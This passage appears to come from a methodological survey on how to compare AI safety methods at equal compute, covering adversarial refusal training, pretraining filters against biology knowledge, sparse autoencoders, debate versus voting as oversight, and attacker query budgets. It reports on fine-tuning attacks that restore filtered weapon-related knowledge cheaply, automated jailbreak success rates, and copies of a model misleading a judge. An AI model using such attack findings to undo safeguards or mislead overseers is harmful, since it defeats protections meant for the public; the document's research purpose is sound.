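CAT takes more FLOPs per step than LAT on all three models, about 10% more on Llama, even though it trains under 1% of the parameters and LAT trains all of them. The formulas in He et al. show the source of the difference.

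| Part of one training step on Llama-3.1-8B | CAT, 10 search steps | LAT, 8 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search, forward | 20ND | 16ND |
| Search, backward | 20ND | 13.5ND |
| Weight update, forward | 4ND | 4ND |
| Weight update, backward | 4ND | 8ND |
| Extra forward pass for setup | – | 2ND |
| **Total** | **48ND** | **43.5ND** |

CAT and LAT both update the weights using one clean and one attacked version of each example. CAT trains only a small add-on, which saves 4ND FLOPs in the update's backward pass. But its search takes ten steps to LAT's eight, and each step backpropagates to the input, whereas LAT's stops at the layer it perturbs. The extra search uses more compute than training only the add-on saves.

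CAT uses more compute than LAT partly because of the number of search steps it is set to run. With eight steps, it would take 40ND, slightly less than LAT. Neither method depends on its particular number of steps, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAPO with one search step made a small model about as robust as CAPO with ten, though it reduced the model's general ability slightly more. A fair comparison at equal FLOPs should let each method use the number of steps that works best for it within the budget. Otherwise, the result may mostly reflect settings taken from earlier papers.

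LAT-ReFT shows the same weak link between trained parameters and compute. On average it trains about one parameter in 8,500, yet it uses only 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT. On one of the two models He and colleagues timed, measured time fell by less than the FLOP estimate. Part of the saving comes from stopping the backward pass at the add-on's layer. The rest comes from running the attack search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the units in certain layers removed. On Pythia, removing these units raised the success rate of the guided attack from 26% to 33%. Removing half of the units raised it to 89%, so saving more compute this way soon makes the model much less robust.

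Readers can also use published formulas to check published totals. For LAT-ReFT on Llama, the formulas give the reported 139.8 × 10^12 FLOPs only if the search runs on the full model. The total therefore seems to leave out the saving from running the search on the smaller copy, and the method may use fewer FLOPs on Llama than the table shows.

### Counting passes per weight update

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares training compute by the number of passes per weight update, because this number does not depend on the model, the hardware or the input. The paper's method looks for the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Repeating this ten times gives the model several independent ways to refuse.

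The table lists the pass counts and the average success rate of six attacks on five models. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer, and DeepRefusal trains it to refuse while one internal refusal signal is blocked.

| Method | Forward and backward passes per update | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented refusal training | 1 and 1 | 11.1% |
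| DeepRefusal | 1 and 1 | 3.3% |
| Fail-closed alignment | about 2 and 2 | 1.6% |
| LAT | 11 and 11 | 2.1% |
| CAT | 11 and 11 | 4.5% |

On these figures, fail-closed alignment uses about 5.5 times fewer passes than LAT or CAT and is at least as robust. It is clearly more robust than the other three methods, but its lead over LAT could be due to chance (p = 0.051). The models it produced also answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for LAT's.

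The ratio of 5.5 is harder to interpret as a difference in compute. Coalson and Hong count two passes for their own method because it processes harmful and harmless examples in separate batches. They note that merging the batches would reduce the count to about one. However, merging would barely change the number of FLOPs, because the method would still process the same examples.

The count for CAT, which Coalson and Hong took from an earlier paper, is instead too high. It includes ten search steps and an update for every example, but in the settings of Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT attacks only about one example in eight and trains normally on the rest. That averages about 2.3 forward and 2.3 backward passes per example over the whole batch, compared with one of each for fail-closed alignment.

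A count per update also leaves out the number of updates. Fail-closed alignment goes through about 9,700 examples in each of its ten rounds, or roughly 194,000 forward and backward passes on single examples. Counted the same way, the CAT run of Xhonneux and colleagues took 234,000. The advantage therefore falls from a factor of 5.5 to about 1.2 over the whole run. This is a rough estimate from two papers with different texts and models, and it omits the compute used to find the refusal signals in fail-closed alignment. Coalson and Hong consider that compute negligible, and they also found that a quarter of the training data worked nearly as well, which would widen the advantage again. Still, their table alone can't show that their method needs much less compute than CAT.

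### When a count of passes is enough

Passes are a good unit if both methods run the same model on texts of the same length, and if each pass goes through the whole model. The researcher should count passes per example over the whole run, since counts per batch or per update depend on how the examples are grouped. Forward and backward passes need separate columns because a full backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. Under these conditions the FLOP count is a weighted sum of the forward and backward counts, so reporting it adds little.

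The comparison needs FLOPs if any of these conditions fails. Differences in model size are the most serious case. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to resist attacks, using 1,000 examples per round regardless of model size. The larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach a given level of robustness, so switching from equal rounds to equal FLOPs reverses the ranking.

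The same reversal can happen within a single defence that uses a second, smaller model. In a hypothetical example, one method makes 12 forward passes through a 1-billion-parameter model and two through an 8-billion-parameter model, while the other makes eight through the larger model, all on texts of the same length. The first method makes more passes (14 against eight) but uses less than half as many FLOPs (56 billion per token position against 128 billion).

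For each line of the ledger, a researcher can record the number of forward passes, backward passes, tokens per pass, and parameters used per token. The researcher should also note whether each backward pass computes gradients for the inputs, the parameters, or both. Anyone can then calculate the FLOPs, or recalculate the total under another paper's counting rules.

The recorded total is also worth checking against the formula. Howe and colleagues found that their software sometimes undercounted FLOPs when it ran on several processors, which affected only their 11.6-billion-parameter model. All the models in that family had trained on the same amount of text, so an attack with a given number of steps should have used the same fraction of each model's original training compute. The largest model's figures didn't fit this pattern, so the researchers corrected them by rescaling.

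## Matching on training tokens, steps or model size

Two training runs matched on tokens give their models the same amount of text to learn from. The runs can still differ several times over in compute, because some methods run the model once on each token and others run it many times. Researchers also match on training steps, which controls less than matching on tokens because the number of tokens per step can vary. Others match on model size, which fixes the number of parameters but not the amount of training.

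### When tokens are the right unit

Matching on training tokens suits claims about data. Suppose a team believes that a model learns to refuse dangerous requests more reliably from explanations of why they are dangerous than from bare refusals. The team can train one copy of the model on 10 million tokens of explanations and another on 10 million tokens of refusals. Matching on the number of examples would be less fair because explanations are longer, so the first copy would train on more text.

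In a test like this, the choice between tokens and FLOPs hardly matters. Both copies have N parameters and go through the same training, so each token takes about 6N FLOPs in both runs. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) gives its four architectures the same number of active parameters, so matching them on tokens also matches them on FLOPs. The two units give different results only when one method uses more FLOPs per token.

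Which dataset produces the best model can depend on the size of the compute budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares unfiltered web text with versions filtered for quality. The unfiltered text produced the worst models at low compute and the best at high compute. With a 15-million-parameter model, however, it showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. These filters select for quality, not safety, but a team with a new safety dataset has the same reason to test it at more than one budget.

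Tokens are also the right unit when data is scarcer than compute. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the supply of high-quality human text grows by about 3% a year, while the amount used for pre-training has grown about fourfold a year. Safety examples that experts have to write or check are scarcer still. If only 5 million tokens of them exist, the useful comparison is how much each method learns from them.

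*DETER* (2026) uses a token match of this kind. It suppresses a model's medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, during pre-training and compares this with RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU gets exactly as many tokens of medical text as the suppression steps processed. The comparison tests what each method achieves with the same amount of medical text, but the two may use different amounts of compute on it.

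A researcher who matches on tokens also has to decide how to count repeated text. Wu and colleagues use an established formula for what repetition is worth:

D′ = U + U R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of times the model rereads them after the first pass, and R\* a constant that sets how fast the benefit fades. For ordinary models they estimate R\* at 4.4. Sixteen passes over a text (R = 15) are then worth only about 5.3 passes' worth of fresh text. Two runs of equal length can therefore differ threefold in useful data, so the ledger should list unique and repeated tokens separately.

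The same study, on sparse training, shows that the choice between data and compute can change a recommendation. Sparse training holds a share of the model's parameters at zero. With a fixed amount of text, error is lowest when about half of the parameters are zero. The share that makes the best use of compute is higher, and it grows with the amount of data.

### FLOPs per training token

The table below applies the counting rules from the previous section to four common safety training methods, assuming that every model involved has N parameters. The last two columns use N = 8 billion.

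Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. A frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, also processes each answer. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward model scores them, and a reference model helps keep the trained model from drifting too far.

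| Method | Work on each token | FLOPs per token | FLOPs for 100 million tokens | Tokens it could use at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Update (6N) | 6N | 4.8 × 10^18 | 100 million |
| Direct preference optimisation | Reference (2N), update (6N) | 8N | 6.4 × 10^18 | 75 million |
| Online reinforcement learning | Generate (2N), score (2N), reference (2N), update (6N) | 12N | 9.6 × 10^18 | 50 million |
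| Adversarial training, eight search steps | Search (8 × 4N), update (6N) | about 40N | 32 × 10^18 | 15 million |

The last column sets the compute budget to that of the supervised run. At equal tokens, adversarial training uses more than six times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. At equal FLOPs, it can train on only 15 million tokens, while supervised fine-tuning trains on 100 million. If adversarial training does better at equal tokens but worse at equal FLOPs, both results can be correct, because the first comparison tests how well a method learns from limited data and the second tests how well it uses limited compute.

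A team with only 100 million tokens can still give supervised fine-tuning the larger budget by training on the text six or seven times. The model learns less from the later passes, but the team can check whether extra training alone would have been enough.

These figures are starting points, and details of the method can change them considerably:

- A reward model with an eighth of the parameters lowers the reinforcement learning figure from 12N to about 10N.
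- A reinforcement learning method that trains another model of the same size to predict rewards adds at least 6N.
- If the researcher stores the reference model's outputs, direct preference optimisation needs the extra 2N only on the first pass through the data.

Researchers should also state which tokens they count. Direct preference optimisation trains on both answers in each pair, so counting only the preferred answers would leave out about half the computation.

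### Why training steps control less

A training step is one update of the model's weights. The batch size determines how much text each step uses, and researchers choose very different batch sizes.

The number of tokens in a training step can differ greatly between runs. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on relevant text to test whether an attacker could restore the missing biology knowledge, and the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Those steps contained about 30,000 tokens each, or 305 million in total. Each step of the original pre-training contained 4.2 million tokens, so the whole attack used as much text as about 73 pre-training steps.

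Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar test on models trained on protein sequences. They fine-tuned for 5,000 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is half as many steps as in the biology attack but more than four times as many tokens. They also estimate that one such attack on the models of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 in rented computing time, if the attacker already had suitable text. Reporting that those models resist 10,000 steps makes them sound much more secure than reporting that their protection costs $50 to undo.

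A count of training steps also leaves out the compute that inner loops add to each step, such as the attack search in adversarial training. Equal step counts make a comparison fair only if both methods use the same batch size, text length and number of passes. In that case, a token count gives the same result and is easier to interpret.

### Equal FLOPs against equal width

In one case from interpretability research, the best-performing method depends on the unit of compute. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept. Its width is the number of features it can learn. The established TopK design computes every feature for each input and keeps only the few strongest.

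*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, by Mudide and colleagues, introduces the Switch autoencoder, which divides its features among several sub-dictionaries, called experts, and uses a small router to send each input to just one of them. If the model's activity is a list of d numbers and the autoencoder has M features, training takes about 12Md FLOPs per input for a TopK autoencoder and about 12Md/E for a Switch autoencoder with E experts.

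With this saving, the researcher can either add features to the Switch design until the FLOPs are equal, or compare the designs at the same number of features, with the Switch design using less compute.

| | Equal FLOPs | Equal width |
|---|---|---|
| Features in TopK | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Features in Switch | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Number of experts | 2 to 8 | 16 to 128 |
| Switch FLOPs as a share of TopK's | about the same | 1/16 to 1/128 |
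| More accurate design | Switch | TopK |

Accuracy here means how well the autoencoder reconstructs the original activity from a given number of active features. All the autoencoders trained on about 820 million tokens, so a reader could not have told from the token count which of the two comparisons they were looking at.

The Switch design does worse than TopK at equal width because each input can use only one expert. Some features are useful for inputs that go to different experts, so several experts learn their own copies. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the features in Switch autoencoders had a near-duplicate, compared with none in TopK. These duplicates take up room that other features could use. At equal FLOPs, the Switch design has enough extra features to outweigh the duplication, and it often reached the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the compute.

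The size of the loss at equal width depends on which part of the language model the autoencoder reconstructs. One test, using eight experts, replaced the original activity with the reconstruction and measured how much of the language model's performance remained. For the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, 99.3% remained with Switch and 99.4% with TopK. For the output of one component of layer 2, 70.1% remained with Switch and 88.8% with TopK.

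The comparison at equal FLOPs matters more to someone with a fixed training budget. Someone who has to store, label or inspect every feature has more reason to compare at equal width, since a dictionary with eight times as many entries takes far more work to go through.

### Later tests of the Switch result

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, later found that a Switch autoencoder reconstructed the activity no more accurately than a TopK autoencoder, even at equal FLOPs. They used the same layer of the same model, GPT-2, and the same number of steps. The Switch autoencoder had 24,576 features in 32 experts, 32 times as many features as the TopK autoencoder's 768.

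The two studies matched FLOPs at very different sizes. Each expert had 24,576 features in the equal-FLOPs tests of Mudide and colleagues, but only 768 in the later study, no more than the length of the list it was used to explain. Experts that small may be unable to hold both common and specialized features. Xu and colleagues also report that their own design trained unstably when they restricted it to a single expert, so the training set-up may have contributed to the result. The later result shows that an advantage at equal FLOPs may hold only at some sizes, but it doesn't refute the earlier one.

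Xu and colleagues then let each input use two or more experts and made the experts smaller, which kept the FLOPs equal. This change and a second one that makes features more distinct together cut reconstruction error by 37% to 43% relative to the best competing method when 32 or more features were active. On a set of biomedical questions, however, the new design preserved the language model's performance only about as well as TopK did. The advantage at equal FLOPs therefore also depends on the metric.

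Matching on training tokens can also hide a design's savings in compute. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) build each feature from a pair of simpler ones, so the encoder, which computes the features, needs less arithmetic. Their main comparisons train every autoencoder on the same number of tokens. The new design can use over 40% fewer FLOPs in the encoder while explaining under 1% less of the activity. Comparing only accuracy at equal tokens would show the slight loss but not the savings. When Kurochkin and colleagues plot accuracy against FLOPs, the design is competitive with strong alternatives.

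In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compared the usual one-layer encoder for sparse autoencoders with a deeper one, using artificial data whose true features they knew. The one-layer encoder identified the features better until training passed a certain number of FLOPs, after which the deeper encoder did better.

Matching FLOPs can remove the difference a study is meant to examine. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) examines what happens inside a small language model when experts replace one of its ordinary layers, leaving less capacity for each token. To equalize FLOPs, each expert would have to be as wide as the layer it replaces, which would eliminate the reduction in capacity. The study therefore matches total parameters. In an additional check at equal FLOPs, the effect kept its direction but was only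 about half as large on one task. Reporting both was useful because the check suggests how much of the effect comes from the reduced capacity and how much from dividing the layer into experts.

### Filtering dangerous text before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology filter in a token-matched comparison, where the filter's extra compute is small enough that its effect can be estimated. The filter used 0.83% as much compute as a training run. About two-thirds of that went to a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote and labelled examples for training the filter's classifier, and most of the rest went to running the classifier over the text.

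The filter's share of training compute depends on how that compute is counted. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the usual six, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. At six, the filter's share would be about 1.2%.

To match total compute, the unfiltered model would have needed about 4.6 billion training tokens beyond its 550 billion. The extra training would hardly have changed the conclusion. On tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7% and a model with the full filter averaged 30.5%. More training on unfiltered text would be unlikely to lower the unfiltered model's score. On general tests, the filtered model scored slightly higher (57.4% against 56.1%), and less than 1% more training would probably not have changed that gap much.

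The extra compute would matter more for a smaller model, because most of the filter's compute depends on the examples and the text, not on the size of the model later trained on that text. The same filter would add about 8% to the training compute of a model a tenth the size, and a researcher should then also report a comparison at equal total compute.

The classifier also uses more compute if it has to process all the data. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword search to clear more than 90% of documents before running the classifier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead run a classifier on every token, so that they can remove medical passages and keep the rest of a document. They describe the compute this takes as a small fraction of pre-training, without giving a figure. By the counting rules, a classifier with 224 million parameters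 would add at least 4% to the training compute of their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and proportionally less for a larger model.

Filtering single tokens also makes "equal tokens" ambiguous. In one version of the method, the model still processes the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. It processes as many tokens as an unfiltered model but is trained to predict fewer of them, so a report should give both counts.

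Rathi and Radford measure the filter's effect by working out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model does. For the largest model, removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000, while removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. These factors measure the loss of medical ability and don't include the compute used for filtering.

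The choice of unit may also explain part of a disagreement about whether filters become easier to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pre-training compute to recover through fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with model size. By the 6ND rule, their figures come to about 0.10% to 0.16% of pre-training compute for a 150-million-parameter model and 0.33% to 0.37% for a 650-million-parameter model.

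But Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. If the protein models had also received data in proportion to their size, and recovery had taken the same number of FLOPs, the larger model's share would have been about 0.08%, and the trend would have reversed. Recovery might well have taken more compute after longer pre-training, and proteins differ from medical prose in other ways, so this calculation does not settle the disagreement. To compare the two trends properly, researchers would need the number of FLOPs used for recovery as well as the share.

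## Matching on samples, queries or generated tokens

Researchers can compare methods that use extra compute on every query by matching the number of responses sampled, the tokens generated, or the total tokens read and generated. These counts differ most in debate, because copies of the model read one another's answers. In some versions, the copies argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers have proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems because a person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to tell which side argues better. Majority voting is the natural method to compare it with.

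### Samples, generated tokens and total tokens

If three copies of a model debate for three rounds, they write nine responses, so a researcher who matches on samples gives the competing method nine votes.

Matching on generated tokens changes that number if debaters write longer or shorter responses than voters do. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, by Ferreira and colleagues, reports that debaters typically wrote 0.6 times as many tokens as nine voters on a set of hard science questions, because in later rounds they started from the other copies' answers and finished sooner.

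Total tokens include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A voter reads only the question, while a debater also reads the other copies' answers from the second round on, and each answer is counted again every time another copy reads it. Reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one, so when both methods run the same model, total tokens are the closest of these units to a FLOP count.

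Even the number of samples can be counted in more than one way. Only the first three responses in this debate are independent, since each later one depends on what the copies have read. A researcher who counts only independent samples would therefore give the rival method three votes. Choi and colleagues used a rival of this kind when they took a vote over the first answers.

### A debate against nine votes

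Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and each model also answered by majority vote over nine samples. They ran both methods on the same 100 problems from each of four tasks. The last three columns give the compute used for debate divided by the compute used for voting.

| Task | Single agent | Debate | Nine votes | Generated tokens | Total tokens | Time |
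|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 1.18 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| Grade-school problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 0.84 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 0.93 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 1.10 | 3.80 | 1.82 |
| **Average** | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 1.06 | 3.42 | 1.61 |

The average ratios also include a fifth task, writing biographies.

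Debate beat a single agent but not nine votes. Compared with nine votes, it showed no measurable gain on three of the four tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, so a researcher who matches on samples or generated tokens would call the result roughly a tie. But debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, enough for about 31 votes instead of nine.

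Most of the benefit of debate came from the models reading each other's answers once. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models. Accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through the fifth. A two-round debate would therefore use less compute than a three-round one and make a fairer comparison with voting.

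Combining different models did not give debate an advantage either. Across 80 three-model teams, debate scored 1.04 points below a nine-sample vote drawn from the same models. But teams of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher when they debated, and one arrangement of four models, with the weakest duplicated, scored 2.8 points higher on academic knowledge. Both gains are relative to a baseline that used the same number of samples, and therefore fewer total tokens.

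The biography task is closer to safety questions, which rarely have a fixed answer to vote on. Judges checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims they could verify, 55.6% were correct after a debate and 64.6% across nine independently written biographies. The second figure pools the claims from all nine drafts instead of measuring a single biography that a user could receive, so it doesn't show that independent sampling would have produced a better answer.

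### Limits that affect only one side

Two methods can be given the same number of samples but unequal chances to finish them. Ferreira and colleagues found two such problems in their own tests, one favouring each side.

The first concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A debate's transcript grows every round, and for five models that reason at length it left no room for the final answers. The software returned empty responses, which counted as wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.84 points in the affected comparison, but by only 0.06 points when Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with a larger window.

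The second problem hurt voting. On the hard science questions, a software setting limited eight models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and voters often ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation. Debaters could still finish by building on an answer from another copy. Under this limit, debate led voting by 3.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate trailed by 0.6 points once the models could use 40,960 tokens.

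A shared token limit doesn't ensure equal use either. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed every method up to 960 generated tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, debate typically used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while a three-sample vote used 26 to 117. Debate beat voting by 3.4 points with one of the two models, but it used several times as many tokens.

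The same ceiling may have put debate at a disadvantage on grade-school mathematics by leaving the debaters too little room to write out their calculations. Hu and colleagues divided the 960 tokens among debate's seven calls, with at most 192 tokens for each, while each of the three voters had 320. One model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. The other did better with debate than with voting (79.3% against 74.7%), but best with a single answer (90.7%).

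Researchers can detect these problems by reporting how many tokens each method actually used and how many responses reached the limit or were empty.

### How many votes equal one debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many votes use as many total tokens as a debate. If the question has p tokens and an answer has ℓ, one vote uses p + ℓ tokens.

In a debate with K agents and T rounds, the model makes KT calls. Each call reads the question and writes an answer, which takes KT(p + ℓ) tokens. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, every agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the sum by the cost of one vote gives

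votes = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(p + ℓ).

The ratio r is the answer's share of the tokens in one vote. If the question and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5. A debate with three agents and three rounds then uses as many tokens as 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15 votes.

The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round. If they reread the whole transcript each round, the count becomes KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r, which is 22.5 votes in the same example.

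The number of votes that the rival should get for this one debate therefore ranges widely:

| What the researcher holds equal | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|
| Independent first answers | 3 |
| Responses | 9 |
| Generated tokens, as Ferreira and colleagues measured them | about 9.5 |
| Total tokens, previous round only, r = 0.5 | 15 |
| Total tokens, previous round only, r close to 1 | 21 |
| Total tokens, whole transcript, r = 0.5 | 22.5 |
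| Total tokens, as Ferreira and colleagues measured them | about 31 |

The value of r is close to 1 when answers are much longer than questions, as they are for models that reason at length. It is also effectively 1 if the software processes the question once and reuses the result, because the question then adds almost no compute to each call.

The measured figure of 31 is higher than 21, the maximum from the first version of the formula for a debate of this size, probably because the debaters in that study reprocessed a growing transcript. The whole-transcript version gives 31 votes when r is about 0.8. Researchers who have token logs should use them, and keep the formula for planning a test or checking a paper that reports only agents and rounds.

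The compute used for rereading grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents debating for three rounds write 30 responses, but at r = 0.5 they use as many tokens as 120 votes, even if they read only the previous round's responses.

Extra votes do not always improve accuracy much, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for how many independent votes a set of n correlated votes is worth:

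effective votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where ρ measures how strongly the errors are correlated. If ρ were 0.2, nine votes would be worth 3.5 independent ones, 15 would be worth 3.9 and 31 would be worth 4.4. No number of votes would be worth more than five. Under that assumption, counting the reread tokens would change the cost comparison a great deal and the accuracy comparison only slightly. With less correlated errors, the additional votes would be worth more.

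### Other comparisons of debate and voting

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran one of the few tests that measure total tokens directly. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as a vote over 22 samples, and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 samples used 13,982 tokens and got about 58% right. Debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens (95% interval for the difference: −6.5 to +3.5). A small benefit from debate is possible, but one of more than 3.5 points is unlikely.

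The content of the debaters' messages seemed to matter little. In a control, each debater read answers to unrelated questions instead of its peers' answers, and accuracy fell only 1.7 points, to 55.0%. A vote over the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by less than a point.

Debate made agreement between copies a less reliable sign that an answer can be trusted. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

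*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with a control that isolates the effect of reading peers' reasoning. Ten copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers twice. In debate, the copies read each other's reasoning before revising, while in the control they saw only their own previous answers. Both conditions produced the same number of responses, but debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate for any of the three models tested.

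Nguyen and colleagues compared debate and voting with equal context windows and equal numbers of agents. They tested five models on four tasks, with seven window sizes and seven group sizes, for a total of 980 comparisons. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, and in the rest the difference was not significant.

Small context windows account for much of voting's lead over debate. With a window of 1,200 tokens and a typical grade-school problem, a voter has 1,008 tokens left for reasoning. Each of three debaters has only 368, because the other two debaters' answers take up 640. With four debaters, each would have 48, but one of the models typically needs about 264 to solve such a problem. Every agent in the experiment got at least 64 tokens, which is still too few.

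At this window size, voting led by 42 points on average, or by 13.7 points without the cases where debaters were down to that minimum. At about 6,000 tokens, the lead fell below one point. Current models usually have much larger windows, so the large leads are weak evidence of how those models would perform. Debate's failure to pull ahead when it had enough room is more informative. Each debater also wrote two responses for every one a voter wrote, so these comparisons gave debate more compute than voting.

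Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of published studies supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. It found 53 leads over a single answer that disappeared against a rival with several samples, but only 15 of those leads had been larger than chance variation. Many of the published advantages were therefore weak evidence even before accounting for compute.

Six of the audit's nine studies set out to check claims about multi-agent systems, so the audit is not a random sample of the literature either. Across eight of the studies, multi-agent systems did worse on average than alternatives given several samples or an equal budget. The ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, found that multi-agent systems had an advantage of about two points at roughly comparable compute. According to Nguyen and colleagues, that study gave each agent its own context, so reading other agents' messages did not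 reduce the room for reasoning.

These results give little reason to use this kind of debate instead of voting when the aim is to get more exam questions right. But almost all of the results come from small open models, and larger models might make better use of one another's arguments.

### Debate for a judge who knows less

Supporters of debate as an oversight method can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. The tests score the accuracy of the group's answer when every copy sees the same evidence, but debate in oversight is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters reach the right decision.

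Majority voting is also weaker in that setting because it cancels out mistakes the copies make independently, but not mistakes they share. If every copy has the same reason to mislead the judge, more votes only make the misleading answer look better supported. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that debate has shown the clearest benefits in oversight research when one side has information the other lacks, citing 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

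Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states part of this argument mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that everyone sees, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only individual agents see, and H the transcript of their debate. Write I(A; B | S) for how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows S. Then

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

The agents produce their transcript from their private evidence and random choices, so if that evidence gives no further information about the answer Y, the transcript can't either.

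This result applies to an ideal reader who already draws every possible conclusion from S. A real judge may still learn from an argument that points out something the evidence implies. So the theorem does not show that debate is useless when everyone has the same evidence, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not claim that it does.

One experiment tested whether agents can combine evidence that is divided among them. Five copies of the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose among four candidates. Every copy saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. The copies had to exchange their private facts to see that the shared ones were misleading.

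| Method | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over five copies with partial evidence | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 samples with partial evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate between five copies with partial evidence | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 34,819 | 24.8% |
| Random guess | – | 25.0% |
| One answer from a copy with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |

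Debate beat a vote that used nearly the same amount of compute by 17 points, but this does not show that the copies combined their evidence. Debate still did worse than guessing, and worse than a control in which the messages were about other questions. The five copies disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of the debates. A copy given all the evidence at the start was right 92.5% of the time, so the model could solve the problem but did not pool the facts through discussion.

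Extra compute can also weaken a rival method, as the voting results show. Each voter tended to choose the candidate that the shared facts favoured, so more votes made the wrong answer more certain. Accuracy fell from 7.7% with five votes to 1.0% with 30. A fair test should let voting use fewer samples than the budget allows, just as it should let debate use fewer rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimated that voting could reach at best 10.9% to 14.8% accuracy within the budget, depending on the statistical method. Debate beat that estimate by only 3.5 to 7.3 points, and the lower figure could be due to chance.

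The experiment had no separate judge. The agents were equals with different pieces of evidence, whereas oversight usually involves a less capable or less informed judge who reads arguments from others. To test oversight at equal compute, a researcher could give the same judge the same number of tokens to read in each condition, such as a debate in one and a single adviser's argument in the other. The ledger should list the judge's reading separately from the debaters' compute. If the judge is a person, reading time may well be the scarcest resource.

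### Counting an attacker's queries

Tests of how well a model resists misuse often give every attack strategy the same number of queries. This counts every query equally, although a strategy may do a lot of other computation between queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated strategies by queries and by FLOPs. The table gives the results for one 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmful requests. A TFLOP here is 10^12 FLOPs.

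| Strategy | Success within ten queries, first set | TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success within ten queries, second set | TFLOPs to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 79.9 | 74% | 88.6 |
| B | 67% | 40.9 | 73% | 37.1 |
| C | 52% | 521.2 | 58% | 482.9 |

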